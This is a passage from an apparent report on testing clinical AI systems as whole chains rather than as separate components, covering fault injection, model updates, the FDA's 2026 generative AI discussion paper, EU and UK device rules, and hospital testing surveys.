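| None | 57.8% |
| Object and activity detector | 68.0% |
| Caption writer | 59.3% |
| Caption chooser | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

Correcting the caption chooser helped more than correcting the detector, which the system's designers had expected to matter most. Correcting the three components separately raised the number of satisfactory captions by 18%, 3% and 27%, and correcting them all together raised it by 50%. Online workers made all the corrections and judgments for $1,850, but radiologists would charge more.

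Some corrections made captions worse. In a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. When workers corrected the list, the caption writer gave a low likelihood to a bear in glasses and produced a caption about a person instead. Nushi and colleagues also withheld from workers any information that the component they were correcting would not receive. Workers who corrected the caption writer, for example, did not see the photograph. For the same reason, an expert who stands in for the stroke detector should see only the images that the detector receives.

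In fault injection, engineers deliberately corrupt an input or an interface and watch what the system does. They might remove some of the images, delay a file by 20 minutes, swap left and right, or attach the previous patient's notes. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research‐Part 4* calls for stress tests of this kind before live use, with inputs such as images badly distorted by metal implants. It would be dangerous for the stroke system to fail without alerting anyone. An acceptable response would be a message that the software has not analysed the scan and that a doctor must read it now.

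Engineers can use fault injection to estimate how often the system mishandles a fault, and the silent trial's logs to find how often the fault occurs. If 1 scan in 200 arrives with images missing, and the system treats a fifth of those scans as normal, about 1 patient in 1,000 is falsely reassured. Engineers can estimate the one-fifth rate from a few hundred corrupted scans, whereas an ordinary sample would need thousands of patients to contain enough incomplete scans.

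### Repeating the validation after a change

A new version of a model can perform better on average but worse for some patients. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of a commercial program on 117,709 Norwegian mammography examinations. The newer version had a higher AUROC (0.928, up from 0.908) and gave the highest risk score, 10, to more of the screen-detected cancers (93.5%, up from 87.1%). However, among 200 interval cancers, it raised 23 to a score of 10 and lowered 24 from 10. It also gave a 10 to more of the healthy women whom radiologists had recalled unnecessarily (31.4%, up from 25.2%).

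If a screening programme follows the MASAI trial's rule of using two readers only when the score is 10, this update changes which women get a second reader. A hospital should therefore compare the versions case by case as well as on average, and review the cases that only the old version got right.

How much of the validation to repeat depends on what the change can affect.

| Change to the stroke system | What to repeat |
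|---|---|
| New detector, foundation model, prompt or threshold | Full replay, then a short silent trial |
| New scanner, scan settings or file format | Replay of scans from that source, then a short silent trial |
| New layout or wording of alerts, or a different team receiving them | Supervised pilot |
| New hospital | Local silent trial and pilot |

When one component changes, an assume-guarantee contract can limit retesting to that component if the contract's assumptions still hold. Otherwise, even a small update warrants repeating the end-to-end validation. Regulators also have their own rules about changes. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* describes a staged process in which testers first check a product's basic functions and then whether its accuracy meets set thresholds. The initial version marked suspicious areas in colour, which is hard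 to see on the monochrome monitors used for mammography. An accuracy test alone would have missed this problem. After the developer fixed it, the product fell short of the accuracy thresholds and needed another round of changes.

If each of the three suppliers releases four updates a year, the hospital could face 12 new configurations annually. Installing the updates together every quarter reduces this to four but delays improvements. Urgent security fixes can't wait, so the replay has to be quick enough to run the same day.

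### Objections and replies

End-to-end validation takes money and time. Experts have to read hundreds of scans, and a randomised trial can take years, although the silent trial by Kwong and colleagues took only about five months. The expense and time are a good reason to reserve randomised trials for products that could do serious harm. Skipping the replay is harder to justify, because the hospital pays for most of the expert readings only once and can reuse them for every later replay, as long as it keeps adding new cases.

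End-to-end tests on samples of an affordable size will not reliably reveal rare harms. A system that fails once in 2,000 scans could process 3,000 without a failure, yet it would fail about five times a year at a hospital that performs 10,000 scans annually. Component tests are better at finding rare failures, because a supplier can run a detector on hundreds of thousands of stored images. Fault injection also helps, but only with faults that somebody has thought of. The hospital therefore needs both end-to-end and component evidence, and has to keep looking for failures once the system is in use.

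A result from one hospital may not apply to another. *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced (2023)* accepts that performance is local and proposes recurring validation at each site instead of a single external test. This is difficult at hospitals with few patients. The smallest of the four Houston centres performs about 50 thrombectomies a year, so it would need about four years to collect 200. Hospitals with the same configuration could pool their cases to estimate sensitivity, and each could use a silent trial to check its own connections, failure rate and number of alerts. Those checks need far fewer patients and would have detected the wrong file format in Toronto.

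The hardest problem is a supplier that changes its model without notice, since the hospital cannot retest a change it doesn't know about. A contract can require notice and a fixed version, but the alerting app's supplier may depend on a foundation model that another company controls. The hospital can also run a fixed set of old cases every night and compare the findings, though not the exact wording, with the previous results. If none of 300 representative cases changes, the hospital can be 95% confident, by the 3/n rule, that any update has altered the findings for fewer than 1% of patients, but a change that affects 1 patient in 1,000 would probably go unnoticed.

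## What the US Food and Drug Administration asks for

A company that wants to sell a stroke detector in the United States generally needs the FDA's permission first. The FDA judges the detector for its intended use, the purpose the company claims for it, such as alerting specialists to a possible blockage. It does not judge the chain of router, detector and alerting app that a hospital builds from three suppliers' products, because nobody has submitted that chain for review. In August 2026 the FDA raised the idea of evaluating products that use generative AI (models that produce text, images or other content) as complete, configured devices. This is not yet policy, and it would not by itself bring the hospital's chain under review.

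### Intended use and what it leaves out

The FDA reviews software by function, which its draft guidance from January 2025 defines as a distinct purpose of the product. A single function can use several AI models. A company that sold the router, detector and app as one product for alerting stroke teams could therefore present them as one function, and would have to show that they work together. If three companies sell them separately, each has to support only its own claim. The guidance is a set of recommendations, so a company may support its claim in another way.

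Some products combine medical functions with ordinary ones. Under a policy published in 2020, the FDA reviews only the functions that make the product a medical device, but the company has to consider whether the other functions could interfere with the medical ones. If the stroke app also carried routine staff messages, the FDA would not review the messaging itself, but the company would have to consider whether a large number of routine messages could delay a stroke alert.

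Federal law excludes some software that supports doctors' decisions from the definition of a medical device, and the FDA updated its guidance on this exclusion in January 2026. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA considers whether the software supports or replaces a professional's judgment, and whether the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation.

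Independent review is an imperfect safeguard. In the experiment by Chanda and colleagues, physicians could check the program's sources, but they often abandoned a correct answer when a citation seemed to support a wrong one.

AI scribes may also fall outside the FDA's oversight. Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions, writes in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) that a scribe is "possibly not" a medical device. If that is right, a scribe can reach thousands of doctors without the FDA examining its components or notes, and buyers have to look for errors like those Fox and colleagues found in nearly a third of notes.

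### The 510(k) route

The FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. Most reached the market through 510(k), a route for moderate-risk devices. The company has to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" in intended use, technological characteristics and performance testing to one already legally on the market.

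The testing depends on what the software is for. In its rules for radiology programs that only alert a specialist or move a scan up the reading list, the FDA asks for standalone performance, since a radiologist will still read every scan in the usual way. For programs that mark suspicious areas to help a radiologist find or diagnose disease, it asks for evidence that radiologists do better with the program than without it. Companies usually provide this with a reader study, in which radiologists read the same cases both ways.

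The FDA evaluates the human-AI team as a whole for some products, but probably not for the stroke detector. Its maker could get clearance by showing that the detector finds blockages on stored scans, without evidence that a stroke team opens the alerts or treats patients sooner.

Equivalence is also judged relative to an older product, so if that product's evidence covered only standalone accuracy, a new product can match it without any evidence about patients. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* points out that a 510(k) clearance does not mean that the device improves patients' health.

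Companies update software often, and a new submission for every update would be slow. The FDA therefore accepts predetermined change control plans, in which a company describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) dates the earliest plans to 2020, several years before Congress authorised them and the FDA issued guidance. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the FDA says in its final 2024 guidance that it expects developers to keep test data away from the algorithm during training.

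A plan covers one company's device, though, not anything a hospital has connected to it. The maker of the lesion segmenter described earlier could correct the device's 10% overestimate under such a plan and pass every test the plan requires. A hospital that had raised its alert threshold to offset the overestimate would then start missing lesions.

### The 2026 discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA's device centre published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. It is neither draft nor final guidance. On the paper's web page, the agency says it is not proposing a change of policy or telling companies what evidence to submit. It also leaves open whether it already has the legal authority to carry out these ideas.

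Formal rules could be years away. Covington compares the paper with one the FDA published on AI devices in 2019, which led to an action plan in 2021 and to the main guidance documents years after that.

The FDA's usual method is to test software on a representative sample of inputs and outputs. This may be impractical for a program that accepts any question and can answer it in countless ways. The agency is therefore considering a "competency-based" approach, loosely modelled on how doctors qualify. A company would test the device's abilities outside the clinic, confirm that it works in clinical conditions, and keep checking it after sale.

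These tests would evaluate the final user-facing device in its intended configuration, "and not the foundation model standing alone or other isolated subcomponent", according to the FDA, as quoted in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The law firm Wilson Sonsini says that a device's prompts, retrieval system, guardrails and user interface, among other things, can make it perform differently from the model inside it.

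This is close to the end-to-end principle. A company selling the best-of-breed system from the abdominal pain study would have to report that the system diagnosed 67.7% of patients correctly, and could not report its components' winning scores instead. But the device includes only the company's own product, so a hospital that feeds the product data from its own scanner or connects it to another supplier's app still has to test the connection.

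### Two measures of risk

How much evidence a company needs would depend on how independently the software acts and how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. The scale of independence has four main steps. Software can give information without directing anyone, such as a risk score for future heart disease. It can direct someone to act, for example by telling a patient to seek emergency care. It can take action under a clinician's supervision, or it can act entirely by itself.

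Innolitics gives several of the FDA's examples, which show that independence alone does not settle the risk.

| What the software does | Less serious if wrong | More serious if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gives information or advice | Suggests hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Advises whether chest pain needs emergency care |
| Acts by itself | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Orders clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

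A company could not lower its product's position by adding "talk to your doctor" to a firm instruction. The FDA is considering whether the same output is riskier when it goes to a patient or a generalist than when it goes to a specialist, who may be better able to spot a mistake. A long conversation can begin with general information and drift into instructions, so the FDA would assess realistic conversations as a whole. It would count both needless hospital trips and missed emergencies as harms.

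Covington identifies several gaps in this framework. The FDA has not said which products count as devices, how much evidence each level of risk would require, or how the levels correspond to the three existing classes of medical device. A company can therefore estimate which level of risk its product would fall under, but not what it would have to prove.

### Ten abilities to test

The paper proposes ten elements for testing outside the clinic, which the FDA calls benchmarking. The FDA would choose among them based on the device's purpose and risk. The examples below come from Innolitics' summary.

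| Area | Element | Examples of what testers would check |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies | Whether the device escalates too late, too rarely or too often |
| Safety | Staying within its role | Whether users can manipulate it, and whether it refuses reasonable requests |
| Safety | Expressing uncertainty | False confidence about disputed or outdated information |
| Clinical proficiency | Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions |
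| Clinical proficiency | Gathering and analysing information | Follow-up questions, settling on a diagnosis too early |
| Clinical proficiency | Calculation | Doses by weight or kidney function, implausible values |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Suitability for people with low health literacy, encouragement of over-reliance |
| Generalisability | Consistency | Repeated, reworded or reordered questions |
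| Generalisability | Performance across groups | Accents, dialects, demographic groups |
| Agents only | Planning and using tools | Noticing a tool's error, getting human approval before an irreversible step |

Companies would set their methods and pass marks in advance. The judges of the answers, whether people or language models, would have to be independent of both the device's maker and the foundation model's developer. The FDA also warns that public benchmarks can be misleading because a model may have seen the questions in training, or the questions may be too easy or not represent real patients.

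These tests would assess the whole device, but ten separate scores can still be misleading in the same way as component metrics. In the experiment by Ravenda and colleagues, GPT-6 Luna was much better at diagnosing complete cases than at conducting the consultation. A device could similarly score well on knowledge and passably on information gathering, but still do badly in a consultation that needs both.

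Pass marks are also harder to set for conversations. A sensitivity of 85% has a clear meaning for a stroke detector, but it is less clear how to score a conversation about chest pain in which the device gives the right advice two questions late.

### Five ways to confirm performance in clinical conditions

The FDA accepts that benchmarking may not fully show how a device will perform in real use. It therefore describes five forms of clinical confirmation, in increasing order of rigour and patient exposure. The last column of this table shows what each would mainly leave untested.

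| Form | What happens | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The device processes past patients' data, with synthetic cases added where real ones are scarce | Live connections and users' reactions |
| Shadow deployment | The device runs in a live workflow with its output hidden | Users' reactions |
| Standardised patient interactions | Trained actors play patients | Real patients and their outcomes |
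| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge the device's output on real cases | Whether care improves |
| Prospective study | Researchers follow new patients, sometimes after random assignment | Any outcome the study does not measure |

The stages resemble the sequence for the stroke system, and shadow deployment is another name for a silent trial. The choice of stage matters because each can expose faults that an earlier one would miss. In the kidney study by Kwong and colleagues, the file-format fault appeared only when the model received new images.

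Not every device would need a prospective study, and the FDA asks how companies should justify a less demanding choice. It also asks how they should set sample sizes when a study has no traditional measure of effectiveness. Wilson Sonsini notes that the FDA might assess the human and AI together as a team, depending on the intended use. That would matter for most products in this field, because doctors using a good program often do worse than the program alone.

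The FDA also has to decide what to compare a device with when there is no single correct answer. It could use the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or the performance of a median clinician in practice. The panel is the harder standard to meet because its members can correct one another. The FDA asks whether a device should sometimes be compared instead with the care patients would otherwise get, such as a long wait for a specialist or no treatment. A device with modest performance might help patients in a clinic with no specialist but harm them in one where it replaced a specialist, so a result from this comparison would hold only where the alternative is the same.

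### Foundation models from other companies

Many medical device makers know little about the foundation model they have bought, so the FDA is considering a voluntary "master file". The model's developer would give the FDA confidential information about the model's design, the origin of its training data, its known failures in healthcare, its guardrails and how updates are announced. Device makers could then refer to the file with the developer's permission, without seeing its contents.

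The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). The FDA would use the file as component evidence. A reviewer could use it to identify likely problems, for instance if the model is known to do badly on children's doses. The weakness is that submission is voluntary. The FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make a voluntary file useful.

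Updates are a more pressing problem because a foundation model's developer may change the model without the device maker asking. The FDA therefore asks how device makers should detect such changes and judge their effects. Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possible ways to do this. Depending on the change, the FDA might expect anything from a note in the device maker's quality records to a new authorisation before the update goes live. A predetermined change control plan could cover some cases in between.

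### More uncertainty before sale, more monitoring after

The FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale if the company monitors the device more closely afterwards. This may be the most consequential question in the paper. The FDA describes three kinds of monitoring. Companies could repeat the benchmarks on a schedule and after each important change, have independent clinicians review samples of real inputs and outputs, or watch for drift, a gradual change in the patients, the data or the device's performance. The FDA also asks whether other AI systems could do some of this monitoring, and who would check those systems.

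Innolitics argues strongly for the exchange. A study done before sale tests one version on one group of patients, often months before launch, and a small company has to pay for it before earning any revenue. Monitoring continues as the product changes and can catch failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics has made this case to the FDA since 2024, and it sells services to the companies that would benefit. Its point about versions is still sound, since the model in the Penda trial was out of date by the time the results appeared.

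The drawback is that patients use the device while the uncertainty lasts. Sampling also finds rare failures slowly. Suppose a device holds 100,000 conversations a month and clinicians review a random 300. If they find no dangerous answers, they can use the 3/n rule to rule out only failure rates above 1%, so up to about 1,000 conversations that month could have included dangerous answers.

Monitoring of this kind can also miss failures that happen after the system produces its output. At Penda, repeated benchmarks and reviews of the advice would have looked good even in the first month, when the advice often arrived too late. The exchange would be safer if companies also had to record what users do with the output. They would need hospitals' help to do this.

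### Comments on the proposal

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, a report from a society of regulatory professionals. The commenters disagree mainly about what to measure, who is responsible and whether the FDA has the authority to act.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose members include device makers, model developers and health systems, supports the two measures of risk but wants clear criteria and worked examples. Without them, it argues, two companies could describe similar products differently. It also fears that a small difference in where a product falls on these measures could bring much heavier requirements, tempting companies to design around the boundary instead of reducing the risk. It opposes treating software for patients as riskier by default, since a tool that prepares someone for an appointment is unlike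 one that tells them to change their medication right away.

The Chamber also objects to the word "competency", because a general claim of competence could suggest human-like ability. It would prefer companies to show how well a device performs specific tasks under stated conditions. The concern about how buyers might read a label is reasonable, but testing only individual tasks is risky. The tasks the Chamber lists include gathering information, forming an assessment and choosing a treatment. The abdominal pain study scored similar tasks before assembling a system that performed poorly.

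Provider groups are pressing for technology companies to take responsibility for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices, arguing that the makers are best placed to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). This seems right for the device itself, since a hospital cannot inspect a foundation model or rerun a company's tests. However, a developer cannot see that one hospital's scanner exports a different file format or that its on-call rota is out of date. Some monitoring can therefore only happen on site, and the FDA has asked how to divide the monitoring among manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals and others.

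Some lawyers question whether the FDA has authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties, and warn of confusion among regulators, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. US states license doctors, so a federal test modelled on medical qualification comes close to regulating what the states regard as their responsibility.

### An audit of 1,357 authorised devices

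The day after the discussion paper appeared, *PLOS Digital Health* published an audit of the evidence behind AI devices already on the market. Rawan Abulibdeh of the University of Toronto and colleagues searched for trials and publications matching the 1,357 devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. The count comes from 2 Minute Medicine's *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data*.

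| | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised | 1,357 | 100% |
| Linked to a registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| With posted trial results | 12 | 0.9% |
| With a matching peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| Evaluated on patient-centred outcomes, such as death or readmission | 3 | 0.2% |

Most of the devices without registered prospective trials are in radiology. AuntMinnie reports such trials for only 3 of 1,059 radiology devices, which implies 31 among the other 298 devices, or about 10%. This fits with the FDA's willingness to clear many imaging products based on standalone accuracy or reader studies.

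An audit of public records can miss evidence. The researchers searched the FDA's device database, a radiology catalogue, ClinicalTrials.gov and PubMed, according to HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices*. They could not see tests that companies had submitted confidentially to the FDA, or silent trials that hospitals had never published. Such a search can also miss a trial registered only in another country, or a paper that doesn't give a program's commercial name. Not every device needs a trial of patients' survival, either. A program that sharpens an image or measures an organ may affect survival too indirectly for such a trial to detect.

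Even if the audit had found only one in ten of the devices tested on patient-centred outcomes, the true number would still be only 30, or about 2%. In a passage quoted in The Medical Republic's *AI health tools not actually tested on health outcomes*, the researchers acknowledge that the three devices they did find were tested on modest samples with limited geographic diversity. They add that other countries have traditionally treated FDA approval as a "de facto passport" for selling AI devices, so devices can be sold abroad with the same gaps in evidence.

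Abulibdeh and colleagues want the FDA to require evidence in stages, as it does for drugs. According to the medical reference service epocrates, companies would test a device on representative past data before clearance, study it in clinical workflows around the time of clearance, and run outcome trials at several centres afterwards. This plan would leave some uncertainty until after a device goes on sale, as the FDA's might, but the later evidence would come from patient outcomes rather than from repeated benchmarks and sample reviews, which mainly assess the device's output.

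## What European, British and international rules ask for

Under European law, a manufacturer whose product is meant for use with other equipment must make sure that the whole combination is safe. But this duty depends on what the manufacturer says the product is for, so it may not cover two products that a hospital connects on its own initiative.

The main law is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), known as the Medical Device Regulation. A device must meet the regulation's safety and performance requirements before a company puts a CE mark on it and sells it. For riskier devices, an independent organisation called a notified body checks the evidence first. The EU has since amended the regulation, and the current consolidated version dates from July 2026.

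### Devices meant to work together

When a manufacturer intends a device to be used with other equipment, Annex I of the 2017 text requires "the whole combination, including the connection system" to be safe and not to impair the specified performance of the devices. If a device must connect to others to work as intended, Annex II requires the manufacturer's technical file to show that the device still meets the requirements when connected. The file must also show that the manufacturer validated the software as used in the finished device.

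These provisions call for evidence about the whole system, but they are stricter about safety than about performance. They protect each device's specified performance but set no separate target for the chain. In the five-component chain described earlier, every component could perform as specified and the system could still be right for only 77 patients in 100. A regulator who objected would have to argue that 23 wrong results in 100 are unsafe, which is easy for a stroke alert but harder for a program that only reorders a reading list.

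The regulation also requires safe and reliable interoperability, which it defines as the ability to exchange and use information without changing the content, communicate, "and/or" work together as intended. On the loosest reading, a manufacturer could comply by showing only that the files arrive and open. The PNG images in the kidney study by Kwong and colleagues arrived and opened, but the model's AUROC was 0.50.

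The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Medical Device Software (MDSW)* (2023) explains how these duties apply to software that depends on a sensor. The group represents the EU's member states, and its guidance is not legally binding. One example is an app that analyses heart rate and blood oxygen from a skin patch made by another company. If the patch is itself a regulated medical device, the app's maker may rely on the patch's compliance, provided people use the patch as its manufacturer intended. The app's maker still has to validate how the two work together in every configuration and arrange to hear about changes to the patch.

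If the sensor is part of an ordinary consumer watch, the app's maker has no such compliance to rely on. The maker then becomes responsible for the sensor's safety and performance when it is used with the app, and must have clinical evidence for every intended configuration.

This sensible division resembles an assume-guarantee contract. Component evidence can provide part of the proof if somebody has guaranteed the component's performance under stated conditions, but the interaction must still be tested. However, the guidance covers software combined with hardware, while a chain of AI programs connects software to software. The general rule in Annex I still applies to such a chain, but there is no equally detailed advice on how to satisfy it.

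### Systems assembled from several products

Article 22 covers companies that combine CE-marked devices and sell them as a system. The company must sign a statement that it checked the devices' mutual compatibility, followed their manufacturers' instructions, and used appropriate internal monitoring, verification and validation. The system gets no CE mark of its own. If the combination stays within each device's intended purpose and limits of use, the system does not need a new conformity assessment, the procedure by which a manufacturer shows that a device meets the regulation.

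Here, component evidence can largely replace evidence about the whole system. If the three models in the best-of-breed system from the abdominal pain study had been CE-marked products, each approved for its own task, an assembler could have confirmed that each accepted the previous one's output and signed the statement. The article does not define "appropriate" validation, so the assembler's own interpretation would have determined whether it also discovered how poorly the system performed.

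The assembler cannot use the short route if the system includes a device without a CE mark, or if the combination is incompatible with the devices' original purposes. The European Union then treats the system as a device in its own right, and the assembler takes on a manufacturer's duties, including a clinical evaluation.

Article 23 requires a company that sells a substitute for a worn or defective component to ensure that the substitute does not harm the device's safety or performance, and to keep evidence of this. A part that significantly changes the device's performance counts as a new device. The corrected lesion segmenter described earlier shows why the first duty matters, because testing the new part alone would have shown only an improvement.

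### Devices that hospitals make themselves

Article 5(5) lets a hospital build and use its own device without a CE mark. Schönfelder, Eberlein-Gonska and colleagues (2026) write in *Collaborative and Cooperative Hospital “In-House” Medical Device Development and Implementation* that the exemption also covers combining or modifying existing devices in-house. That makes it the most relevant provision for a hospital that assembles its own chain.

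The hospital has to meet several conditions:

- It uses the device only on its own premises, does not transfer it to another legal entity, and does not make it on an industrial scale.
- It works under an appropriate quality management system and documents the device's design, purpose and performance.
- It justifies why no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs at the appropriate level of performance.
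- It publishes a declaration that the device meets the requirements of Annex I, or explains which ones it does not fully meet and why.
- It reviews experience from clinical use and corrects any problems.

Annex I still applies, so the hospital needs evidence that its whole combination is safe. No notified body checks that evidence before patients are exposed, although national authorities may ask for it and inspect the hospital. The strength of the evidence therefore depends heavily on the hospital's own staff. Schönfelder and colleagues recommend silent trials. For one in-house tool that drafts discharge letters, they suggest a trial that randomises whole wards and measures both writing time and letter quality. The project that produced the tool covered development but not clinical testing.

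The condition about equivalent products also means that a hospital cannot use the exemption just to save money by linking two cheap programs if a company already sells an integrated product that meets the same need.

### Three kinds of clinical evidence

The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Clinical Evaluation (MDR) / Performance Evaluation (IVDR) of Medical Device Software* (2020) sets out three kinds of evidence, adapted from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum's 2017 document on software.

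| Kind of evidence | What the manufacturer shows | Example for a stroke detector |
|---|---|---|
| Valid clinical association | The output relates to a real condition | A blocked artery on an angiogram indicates a treatable stroke |
| Technical performance | The software reliably produces the right output from its input | It finds the blockages that experts see |
| Clinical performance | Intended users get clinically relevant results in the target population | Stroke teams can use its alerts to identify the right patients |

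Evidence for the first two can come from published research and stored data. For clinical performance, under the guidance, the manufacturer should test the software with every intended user group, in the conditions where they will use it. This covers more than standalone performance, but it need not include a trial that measures patients' health. An accurate diagnosis can count as a clinical benefit in itself. The guidance suggests that a prospective study may be necessary if the output affects treatment or predicts a patient's future condition, and accepts retrospective analysis in other situations.

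For some products, it accepts still less. For example, published research, technical tests and a usability assessment may be enough to show that a program that outlines organs on CT scans and detects aneurysms, fractures and cysts conforms. In the knee scans studied by Desai and colleagues, the usual score for outlines was a poor guide to the accuracy of the tissue measurement, so such evidence would be weak support for any product that uses the outlines in a further calculation.

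The guidance also allows manufacturers to validate the clinical performance of modular software one module at a time "when the functionality of the modules is independent of the other modules". If combining the modules changes the product's intended purpose, the manufacturer should evaluate the final configuration as well.

Read strictly, this excludes most of the systems discussed so far, since a component that works from another's output does not function independently of it. A manufacturer could read it more loosely and argue that each module has its own function and that the combination's purpose has not changed. The alarm system studied by McDonnell and colleagues shows why that reading is dangerous. When one classifier became more accurate, the system's purpose stayed the same, but the system under-rated more alarms.

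### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds a second set of duties for "high-risk" AI. Schönfelder and colleagues explain that this category includes AI-enabled medical devices in class IIa or above, which means most diagnostic software.

These duties do not apply to medical devices yet. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a law amending the Act took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the date for high-risk AI in regulated products, including medical devices, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports. The date for stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment and education is 2 December 2027. The European Parliament says the delay is meant to ensure that the necessary standards and support are in place first.

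As adopted in 2024, the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage its risks, control the quality of its data, keep logs and reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. The provider must also design the system so that people can oversee it and remain aware of automation bias. These duties apply to the complete AI system, so a provider cannot meet them with a foundation model's test scores alone. But the Act does not require an experiment to show that human oversight works, and the study by Chanda and colleagues suggests that it may not.

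Since August 2025, separate rules have required companies that supply general-purpose models to give developers who build on those models enough documentation to understand their capabilities and limits. Many open-source models are exempt. This documentation is component evidence, similar to the master file that the FDA is considering, except that the European duty is compulsory. It should help the maker of a clinical product decide what to test, but it does not show how the model performs with that maker's prompts, data and users.

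The law may change again. In December 2025, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) set out simpler rules for medical devices and a change to the list of product laws that determines how the AI Act applies to these devices.

### Britain and the international principles

Great Britain's device regulations date from 2002 and are based on the European directives that the Medical Device Regulation replaced. They similarly require a combination of devices to be safe as a whole.

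The British regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), opened the AI Airlock in 2024 to find out where existing rules fit AI badly. In this "sandbox", companies, regulators and health service staff work through the problems of real products under supervision. The first round examined issues such as invented content in generated text, explanations that clinicians can use, and monitoring after installation, all of which are hard to assess from a component score. Taking part is not approval, so products still need the usual evidence.

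The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) publishes an evidence standards framework to help the health service decide which digital health technologies are worth using. It extended the framework to AI in 2022. Under the framework, software that diagnoses or guides treatment needs more evidence than administrative software. Companies should show that such diagnostic or treatment software is effective compared with current care and that its benefits can be achieved in practice. These standards come closer to testing the whole course of care than most device law does, but they are advisory.

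The International Medical Device Regulators Forum published ten principles of good machine learning practice in January 2025. One is that assessment should focus on the performance of the human-AI team in the environment where the product will be used, and another is that testing should take place under clinically relevant conditions. Under the first of these, the relevant score in the trial by Goh and colleagues would be that of the physicians using GPT-4, not the higher score GPT-4 achieved alone. The principles are not binding until a national regulator adopts them, and they do not specify how large or rigorous a study should be.

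### Two approved products in one hospital

Suppose a hospital has two approved programs for lung scans. The first reports the average diameter of each nodule, a small spot that is occasionally cancer. The second recommends a follow-up scan if a nodule's longest diameter is 8 mm or more. Under its instructions, a radiologist should measure the nodule and type in the result. To save time, the hospital's engineers send the first program's measurement straight to the second.

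A patient has a nodule 10 mm long and 5 mm wide. The first program correctly reports an average of 7.5 mm. The second program uses that figure and recommends no follow-up, which is correct for 7.5 mm. The patient misses a scan even though both programs worked as specified.

| Regime and situation | Who has to show that the combination is safe |
|---|---|
| EU, a manufacturer presents its program as working with the other | That manufacturer, with proof that its program meets the requirements when connected |
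| EU, a company sells the two as a system | The company, with a compatibility statement or, if the system goes beyond the programs' intended purposes, a full assessment |
| EU, the hospital links them for its own patients | The hospital, if the link modifies a program or changes its intended purpose |
| Great Britain | The manufacturer for a combination it intends; the hospital for a link it builds, mainly under health service safety standards |
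| United States | Each company for its own product's claims; the FDA does not review the hospital's link |
| International principles | Nobody by law |

In the EU, the hospital in this example is probably responsible, because its engineers removed a measurement that the second program's instructions assign to a radiologist. Under Article 16, anyone who changes a device's intended purpose, or modifies it in a way that may affect its compliance, takes on the manufacturer's duties. The hospital could try to use the in-house exemption instead, but it would have to show that the linked programs meet Annex I and that no equivalent product would do.

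The answer is less clear if the second program's instructions allow a "diameter" from any measuring software. The hospital could say that it used both programs as intended. The second manufacturer had to describe which equipment can safely be used with its program and any known restrictions, so it might be at fault for not specifying the longest diameter. It could reply that it had never heard of the first program. A lawyer might need months to settle the question, but the hospital could have found the problem in an afternoon by running a few dozen old scans through both programs and comparing the recommendations with a radiologist's.

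## What hospitals and health systems check before and after deployment

Most US hospitals that use predictive AI reported in a survey that they test at least some of it on their own patients. But the survey questions were about models, so a hospital could answer yes without having tested the complete system its staff use. Independent hospitals test the least. They may also lose the most when a federal rule takes effect on 28 December 2026 and ends a requirement for developers to disclose how they validated their models.

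### Testing by American hospitals

The newest national figures on local testing come from a 2024 American Hospital Association survey, which 2,253 hospitals answered (a 51% response rate). *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analysed the 1,587 that used predictive AI, such as sepsis alerts or models that estimate who will miss an appointment. Hospitals were asked what share of these models they had evaluated with their own data or their health system's.

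| Type of evaluation | At least a few models | All or most models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after installation | 79% | 58% |

Very few hospitals said they tested nothing. For accuracy, about 3% said they had not tested, and another 15% answered "don't know". The survey's instructions directed it to the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology, so at those 15% even that person could not say whether anyone had checked.

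Testing varied widely between types of hospital. These are the shares that had evaluated all or most of their models.

| Hospital | Accuracy | Bias | After installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a health system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
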